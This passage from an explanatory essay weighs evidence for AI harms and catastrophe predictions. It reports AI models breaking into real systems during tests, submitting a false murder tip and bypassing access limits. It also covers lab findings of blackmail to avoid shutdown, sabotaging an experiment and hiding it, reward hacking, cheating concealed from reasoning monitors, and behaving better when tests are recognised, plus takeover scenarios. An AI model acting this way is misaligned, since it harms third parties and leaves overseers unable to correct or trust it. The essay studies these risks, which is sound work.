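Unlike the parents in the MMR case, the plaintiffs in these lawsuits have records of the conversations. Part of the mechanism can therefore be inspected, since a transcript can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion or discussed a method of suicide, though not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of almost 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose use of chatbots seemed to have made them worse, most often by feeding delusions. Like most first reports about drugs, these are suspicions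 from doctors who know their patients, with no comparison group. A link between chatbots and suicide or psychosis is plausible but has not been settled.

### When models act outside their instructions

People deliberately misused AI in the frauds and the Binance theft. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed cases in which their models acted on real computer systems in ways nobody had asked for.

In July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet. The damage included stolen credentials and a compromised company application. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they were doing what the testers wanted,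 but to the wrong targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate than four in 481 million. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with its safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, since the test conditions were unusual and the 481 million transcripts include many tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

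Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder behaviour in four categories. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in one case a model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to search a database without paying. Anthropic said most cases were a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

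The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page had no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

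The tip went to spam and never reached the detectives, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal and says that, as far as it knows, none involved customer data. That description fits the known damage, which consists of a false tip that nobody read, some unpaid fees, and work for the agencies that had to check their systems. However, the company is judging its own models. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but called for independent verification.

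Other companies have had similar trouble. In July, OpenAI's agents allegedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, which led to a lawsuit. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The February judgement that AI could not yet carry out a whole cyberattack alone is now partly out of date, because in these events models got into real organisations without a person directing each step. The events do not amount to a loss of control, since Anthropic could still stop its models. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. Judging whether such cases foreshadow something worse requires extrapolation.

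### The largest harm so far

Of the AI harms with good evidence behind them, crashes caused by driver-assistance systems have probably killed the most people. The 14 deaths in the American investigation are a minimum, since they cover only one manufacturer's crashes up to August 2023.

AI may have contributed to larger harms, but the evidence for these is weaker. In 2017 Myanmar's army and its allies killed around 10,000 Rohingya, according to a cautious estimate by UN investigators, and drove more than 700,000 out of the country. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's recommendation algorithms, which are a form of AI, had spread hatred of the Rohingya beforehand. If the algorithms caused even 1% of the killings, they caused more deaths than the crashes did. But the army planned and carried out the attacks, and nobody has found a way to estimate how many people would have died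 without Facebook. AI may also have deprived a great many young people of their first job, if the gap the Stanford economists found is mainly due to AI.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets one of the lowest official thresholds for an AI catastrophe. It covers certain incidents, such as an AI model evading its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Tesla crashes killed people one or two at a time. The Binance theft passed the financial threshold, but people planned and directed it.

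Most warnings of AI catastrophe are about disasters that would kill far more than 50 people. A disaster that killed a million people would cause about 70,000 times as many deaths as the 14 in the Tesla investigation.

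## What do predictions of AI catastrophe rest on?

Nobody has seen AI cause a catastrophe, so people who predict one argue from trends in what AI can do, laboratory tests and smaller incidents. Their most serious prediction is that humans will lose control of AI. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and be in charge on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

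The prediction has five steps, and a catastrophe of this kind requires all of them:

1. Developers build systems far more capable than today's.
2. Those systems pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. People fail to notice this, or notice and cannot correct it.
4. The systems gain the means to do harm on a huge scale.
5. They use those means.

### How fast AI is improving

Researchers can measure how capable AI is now. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent at that time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

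That is roughly four doublings in 13 months. One more would take the score to about 83%, and a second would exceed 100%, so this trend cannot be extended very far. Even a perfect score would show only that AI can match human freelancers, whereas the prediction depends on systems that people cannot outwit. AI has already surpassed human experts in some narrow fields, including parts of cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret.

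Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that if developers do not slow down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. The capability of today's models is measured, but his forecast extends a trend, and Christiano himself thinks superintelligence will probably take longer than a year.

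### Laboratory tests of misbehaviour

Most of the evidence that AI systems pursue unintended aims comes from invented scenarios. In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive who was having an affair was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. When they asked Claude to first judge whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it decided it was being tested.

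*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), used newer models and subtler scenarios. In one, the model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the project leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the training run load a file of zeros, so the experiment did nothing. It then reported a successful run, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked precise questions.

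The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and another AI system sorted the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. One other model hid a minor change once, and the remaining ten hid nothing in 200 runs. But most of the models sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team, and one did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

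Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them against particular models, so these percentages do not estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary work. A low score may only mean that nobody had found the right scenario for that model. With only 20 runs, a model that secretly sabotaged this experiment 10% of the time would also have a 12% chance of showing no sabotage (0.9²⁰).

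Another experiment shows how unintended aims might arise. Anthropic trained a model in coding environments it had used to develop Claude, and the model learned to cheat on its tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained it to do any of these things.

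### Training that reduces misbehaviour

Other results are more reassuring. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways. Before retraining, it misbehaved in 22% of runs across three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, brought the rate close to zero.

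By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) had passed the blackmail test without a failure. Anthropic also had Claude research ten measured failures of alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. Claude found fixes for all ten, and the best fixes worked on larger models and on tests Claude had not seen.

A model that passes the tests may still behave badly elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on advice about dilemmas generalized better. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

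Models can also recognise tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research into the inner workings of models, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, except when it recognises a test, when it never does. If it recognises 20% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8%. If a later version recognises 90%, they will measure 1%, even though it behaves just as badly outside the laboratory as the earlier version did.

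The error may also go the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that hid its sabotage most often, said in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so it may have been acting out what it took to be fiction. Sabotage was slightly more common in those runs (seven of 12) than in the others (four of eight), but the difference is too small to show whether the model was acting.

### Whether people would notice and could correct it

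Developers monitor their models mostly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning, but both can mislead. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers can partly compensate by inspecting a model's internal activity, but those methods are still immature.

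The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how this works outside a constructed scenario. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation, but later decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. When researchers replayed parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One kind of automated monitor would have missed this case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Another kind, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

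People have also been slow to notice these incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January 2026. In August, while gathering records for outside investigators, the company noticed that the search had left out some transcripts, and it then found the break-in. OpenAI said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In each case, however, people eventually found out, and the companies could still switch off or retrain the models. No one has observed an AI system that people could not correct.

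Christiano thinks correction could fail for political as well as technical reasons. A capable system could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the problem was the AI, the company or the government (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). That is plausible, since people often disagree about who is to blame in a crisis, but nobody has seen an AI system do it.

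### Gaining and using the means of mass harm

An AI system without a body would most easily do damage through computers. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). No AI system is known to have taken over a power grid, a weapon or a factory against its owners' wishes.

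For the last step, there is only an argument. A system with almost any goal might treat people as an obstacle if they could switch it off, and so have a reason to disable them first. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if humanity could not keep its environment habitable. The evidence therefore becomes weaker towards the end of the chain:

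| Step | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Far more capable systems | Measured gains, extended as a trend | Present ability measured, future ability extrapolated |
| Unintended aims | Invented scenarios, real break-ins during tests | 2, or 3 if the break-ins are true precursors |
| People fail to notice | Hidden sabotage in tests, real incidents found late | 2–3 |
| People cannot correct it | Argument | 1 |
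| Means of mass harm | Skill at hacking | 2 for computer attacks, 1 for physical means |
| Use of those means | Argument | 1 |

### Deliberate misuse

Another prediction is that people will use AI to make pathogens or attack computer networks. This requires no assumption about AI systems' goals, because some people already want to kill on a large scale. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. It failed to harm anyone that way, and then killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with nerve gas. Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so we know without extrapolating what a pathogen can do once it spreads.

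Forecasters have to extrapolate how much AI would help the attacker. AI can clearly help with written questions. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked expert virologists difficult questions about laboratory work in their own specialities. The experts got 22% right on average, while OpenAI's o3 model got 44%. A 2025 trial by the research group Active Site found no clear benefit in practical work. In that trial, 153 beginners spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. The trial is evidence that knowing the answer was not the main obstacle for beginners, but it is little guide to how much a current model would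 help an experienced biologist.

No recorded attack has used a pathogen made with AI, so this prediction is a mixture of grades 1 and 2. Predictions about computer attacks rest on more evidence, since criminals and spies already use AI and the losses from their attacks are measured. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell the defences they recommend.

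A more specific warning came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

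They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not publish their methods, but both companies now plan to switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record (December 2026).

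This is good evidence that AI can find such weaknesses, but it doesn't show that anyone has exploited them. The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, so somebody else's AI could find them too. The danger therefore depends on how quickly organisations replace the old cryptography. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 10% chance each year of finding a usable weakness. The risk is then 10% if the replacement takes one year and 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if it takes five. Like the Year 2000 bug, this is a known flaw with a known repair, but the Year 2000 bug had a fixed date and no attackers.

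### The warners' case

Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) how people could lose control of AI. Developers train models by rewarding success at tasks, and models sometimes learn to cheat. Developers then penalise the cheating they can see, which may teach a model to cheat only where it will not be caught. A sufficiently powerful model could best avoid penalties by making sure that people can never detect its cheating or retrain it. On this account, a very capable system that pursues a high score could take over without hating people or having a long-term plan.

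Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, puts more weight on the gap in intelligence. He compares people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and says nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argue that the danger comes from building agents, which are systems that pursue goals in the world. They think training such systems to imitate or please people can produce deception and a drive for self-preservation, and they propose developing AI that explains and predicts but does not act.

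None of these writers claims that today's models could take over. Christiano writes that existing systems will not. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Anthropic (2025) argued that its own models of that summer posed no significant risk of actions leading to catastrophe. Those who warn of catastrophe and the sceptics therefore disagree mainly about how far evidence from present models can be extended to future ones.

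Christiano puts the risk of a takeover within a year at nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at about a third. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that the other four steps together have about a 30% chance once it exists, which is equivalent to about 74% for each step, given the ones before it (0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30). Someone who accepted his forecast of superintelligence but gave each later step 30% would put the risk of takeover at about 0.3%. No experiment so far can show whose estimate is closer, because they disagree mostly about steps at grade 1.

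### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish capability from power, since even a very capable system can do little harm if people limit what it has access to. They expect that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would first fail at many smaller tasks, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They would rely on familiar safeguards such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, which work even if the AI's aims are wrong.

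Either side of this argument can cite the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, in which case an ordinary precaution would have been enough. But two leading AI companies with strong reasons to be careful let their models out of their test environments, and Narayanan and Kapoor's defence depends on people taking ordinary precautions every time.

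In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues look at how one species has driven another extinct. The causes were competition for resources, hunting or changes to the environment, and the more intelligent species did not always win. The spread of plants in the Devonian period, for instance, probably helped to wipe out many animals. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, because AI depends on them for its chips and electricity. They do not rule out extinction, and they list developments that would make the danger more realistic, such as a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, or AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

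Neither checkpoint has been reached. However, the essay is about extinction, and a takeover in Christiano's sense could come earlier. An AI system could take over while it still needed human workers, just as farmers depend on their animals without giving them a say. It might also persuade or pay those workers. The essay concedes that AI could manipulate people, but argues that the right response is education and better defences against fraud.

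*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the most sweeping objection, that none of three phenomena required for catastrophe had been observed: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction. A year later, the list needs some revision.

No one has yet observed sustained self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors without human direction. It looks closer now that AI systems do parts of AI research themselves. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic may be on the verge of it. El Louadi's evidence of a slowdown was weak even in 2025. He cited a fall in yearly gains on a well-known test from 16.1 points to 3.6, but scores on that test were approaching the maximum. A rise of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30% of the remaining errors, almost as much as the 32%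 removed by a rise of 16 points from 50%.

Models have shown strategic awareness in tests, at least in a limited form. Before it sabotaged the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would restart it. Christiano also describes a real case from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude. The model had posted malicious code on a public site, and when the software's maintainers obstructed it, it hid evidence and invented a user to pressure them.

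So far, no AI system has killed people in pursuit of an aim of its own, and training has removed many of the failures that researchers found. El Louadi complains more broadly that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as job losses and the concentration of power. But his list of "observable" harms includes more than 300 million jobs at risk, which is itself a forecast.

### Are present incidents precursors?

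Engineers designed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would never damage the rubber O-rings that sealed them. Gas damaged a ring on the second flight, in 1981, and the same damage appeared on later flights. Because those shuttles all returned safely, managers began to accept it. On one flight the gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which the seal would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

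On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made Challenger's boosters advised against launching the next morning because cold stiffens the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Managers replied, correctly, that rings had been damaged on warm days as well as cold ones, but they were looking only at flights with damage. All four flights with joints at 17°C or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. Challenger's joints were close to freezing at launch, and one failed, killing all seven people aboard.

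The erosion passes three tests of a true precursor. It had the same cause as the disaster, hot gas reaching the seal. The path from minor damage to disaster was short and credible, because a ring that erodes a little further lets the gas through. And the erosion became more frequent as conditions approached those of the accident. The Year 2000 fault met the first test but not the second, since a wrong date in one computer rarely made others fail.

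Christiano argues that the same behaviour that leads a model to hack into Hugging Face to get a reward could lead a more capable model to try to overthrow a government, without any other fundamental change. Anthropic's investigation partly supports him. It traced the break-ins to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task, and the recklessness is close to what his mechanism predicts. But it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in those four cases, so they are poor precursors for the other version of the prediction, in which a model secretly pursues a long-term plan.

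The path from small harms to large ones is much harder to establish. Häggström describes one in which a group of AI agents takes control of the company that built it, copies itself outside the company, takes over the internet's infrastructure with billions of copies and then overthrows the American government. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours, without coordinating with others. Several things that have never happened would have to happen to get from those incidents to Häggström's scenario, whereas a colder morning was enough to make the O-rings fail.

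The available figures on how often models misbehave do not show a simple rise with capability. When Anthropic rebuilt the worst incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has also generally declined from one production model to the next. However, Anthropic considers the 2026 incidents more severe than anything it had reported before. The number of harmful actions can also rise while the rate falls. If the rate drops from 80% to 30% but companies run such tasks three times as often, the total rises by an eighth. The newer models also acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently against real targets.

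Before the Challenger launch, engineers looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage but left out the flights without damage. Incident databases have a similar gap because they omit uneventful runs. To know whether misbehaviour becomes more common as models improve, researchers need to count those runs as well as the incidents, for each model and kind of task. On present evidence, the incidents are plausible precursors of larger accidents with reckless AI agents, such as a costly attack on the wrong network, but they are much weaker evidence of a future AI takeover.

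### Which earlier warnings it resembles

The prediction of a loss of control is at grade 1 as a whole because its last steps are at grade 1, even though tests and incidents support the earlier steps. The warning about CFCs also started at grade 1, with several of its steps already measured in laboratories. But a chlorine atom reacts the same way in a flask as in the stratosphere, while an AI model may behave differently in a test than in use, and companies replace their models every few months. The ozone forecasts also left out the reaction that did the most damage, and forecasts about AI could likewise leave out a danger or a safeguard.

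The Kuwait oil fires are the less favorable comparison for predictions of AI catastrophe. That forecast was wrong mainly about how high the smoke would rise, which nobody had measured. Nobody has measured the step from a reckless agent to one that people cannot stop, either. A few flights through the smoke settled the question about Kuwait, but no equally safe measurement could show what a superintelligent system would do.

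Penicillin resistance may be the closest analogy to Christiano's mechanism. Too small a dose kills the weaker bacteria and leaves the resistant ones, much as penalizing visible cheating may leave a model that cheats invisibly. Baker and colleagues have produced this hidden cheating in a laboratory, as others had produced resistant bacteria before Fleming gave his warning. The analogy fails at the next stage, because resistant bacteria spread by themselves, whereas an AI model so far spreads only when people choose to copy and run it.

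## Should action wait until harm has been measured?

People who doubt a warning often point out that nothing terrible has happened yet. How much this counts against the warning, if at all, depends on how likely a quiet period would have been if the warning were right. Whether to act is a separate question, because a precaution can be worth taking even against a danger that probably isn't real.

### How much a quiet period proves

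Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In terms of odds, it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the warning is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose a warning implies a 20% chance of disaster every year, an official thinks it 30% likely to be right, and there will be no disaster if it is wrong. The chance of five years without a disaster is then 33% (0.8⁵) if the warning is right and 100% if it is wrong. After five such years, the official's odds that the warning is right fall from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 0.14, a probability of about 12%. After ten, the probability would be about 4%.

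Now suppose the warning is that disaster will follow only after a technology passes some threshold, which it has not reached. Five years without a disaster are then certain whether the warning is right or wrong, so the official should still give it a 30% chance of being right. Suppose instead the official thought that, if the warning was right, there was a 10% chance the threshold was low enough for the disaster to have happened already. Five years without one would then lower the 30% only to about 28%.

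A period without known harm is also weak evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed the harm. This applies to Hayhurst's 27 months without a known poisoning from leaded petrol, and to the first 15 years without cases of a disease that, like mesothelioma, takes decades to appear. Often few people are looking for harm. According to the European Environment Agency, in the two decades before 2013 the EU spent only about 3% of its €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards.

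Rare disasters are hard to rule out even under close observation. Space shuttles flew 24 missions safely before Challenger exploded. The philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that NASA's managers had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights were almost certain on the managers' figure, but still 79% likely on the engineers'. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers a 44% chance of being right after those flights. The explosion then multiplied the odds in the engineers' favour by 1,000.

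### Which form do AI warnings take?

Some warnings about AI include a timeframe, such as the August 2026 warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. If few such attacks occurred in 2027, that would count against the warning, unless preparation had prevented them.

The prediction that people will lose control of AI mostly depends on AI crossing a threshold. Neither Christiano nor the sceptics expected existing systems to take over, so the absence of a takeover so far supports neither side.

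Waiting can test Christiano's forecast for the coming year. If someone gives his view a 30% chance of being right, and takes it to imply a 10% risk of takeover each year, one year without a takeover should reduce that 30% to about 28%, and three should reduce it to about 24%. A year without superintelligence would count against his timetable but would provide little evidence about whether a superintelligent system would seek control.

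If people who warn about AI models do not say how capable a model must be to cause harm, they can raise that threshold each time a stronger model turns out to be harmless. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's chatbots, for fear that people would use it to produce spam and disinformation. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was exaggerated for GPT-2, and people could reasonably have given the next such warning a little less weight. But criminals now use much stronger models for fraud, so OpenAI seems to have correctly predicted how text generators would be misused while underestimating how capable they would need to be.

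Waiting to see whether a predicted catastrophe happens is a slow way to test the prediction. In the meantime, researchers can measure the separate steps of the argument, such as whether models hide misbehaviour and whether people can correct it.

### Cosmic rays as a safety test

Occasionally the conditions that people fear have already occurred in nature. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva, collides protons at very high energies. Before it started, critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Nobody had seen either happen, so the evidence was grade 1.

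CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, asked five physicists to review its safety. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, compared it with cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the Earth:

1. Each of the collider's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its working life.
2. Every second, each square centimetre of the Earth receives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays that collide with at least as much energy.
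3. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10²² such rays have hit it.
4. Nature has therefore carried out the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun.

Both still exist. If each programme had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth, its chance of surviving 100,000 of them would be less than 1 in 10⁴³.

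The physicists discussed a weak point in this comparison. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Ellis and colleagues replied that even a fast black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun if it were electrically charged. A neutral one might not, but it would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser, and these stars have survived too.

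*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider in court, traces how the safety case changed. CERN's 2003 report relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, which no experiment has confirmed directly. The 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays, but the detailed analysis behind it depended on eight particular white dwarfs, so judging safety by this argument alone would still mean relying heavily on a few stars.

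A calculation can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's tiny probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist mentioned a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of disaster is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in a billion, almost all of it from the possible flaw. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, that is an average of eight deaths.

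Both of those figures are guesses, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Having independent arguments also greatly reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. If the evaporation argument and the cosmic-ray argument each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in a million. The collider has been running at high energy since 2010, apart from long shutdowns, without any sign of the feared effects.

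### Can survivors trust their own history?

If the collider had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history a biased guide to the worst disasters. Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption that only 10% of intelligent species survive. About 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 still have inhabitants after theirs. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors took 9% as the true risk, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

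The bias is larger for deadlier events. If the eruption killed everyone, any surviving species would find no such eruption in its past, whatever the true risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events certain to cause extinction. They say, for example, that the Earth's age cannot show that particle colliders won't trigger vacuum decay, a speculative collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything in its path.

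Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already avoided the problem by using the date the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most planets with observers would have formed early, before a disaster reached them. But the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least 1,000 times as common as those in accelerators, so the annual risk from accelerators is at most about one in a trillion.

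Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the original argument because survival is itself evidence about the risk. Suppose that eruptions always kill everyone, and that the risk of one is equally likely to be 50% or 1% every million years. After ten million years, about one planet in 1,000 would still have life at the higher risk, compared with 90% at the lower. The survival of life on Earth therefore favours the lower risk by about 900 to 1. Thomas agrees that survivors see a milder history than a typical planet's, but calculates that this effect and the evidence from survival cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide to the risk.

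The disagreement depends on whether our own existence counts as evidence. If there are so many planets that some would have life under either theory, one can argue that finding ourselves on a surviving planet doesn't favor either theory. Thomas treats it like any other observation, as evidence for the theory that makes it more likely. That seems the simpler view, though philosophers still disagree about how to reason from the number of observers.

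The dispute matters less for new technologies. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover dangers that people create, such as engineered microbes, because nothing equivalent has already happened billions of times in nature. Advanced AI also lacks such a natural precedent.

### When does precaution pay?

A danger can be unlikely and still worth preventing. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, and the harm has a probability *p*. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, while the precaution costs *C* for certain. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

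*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

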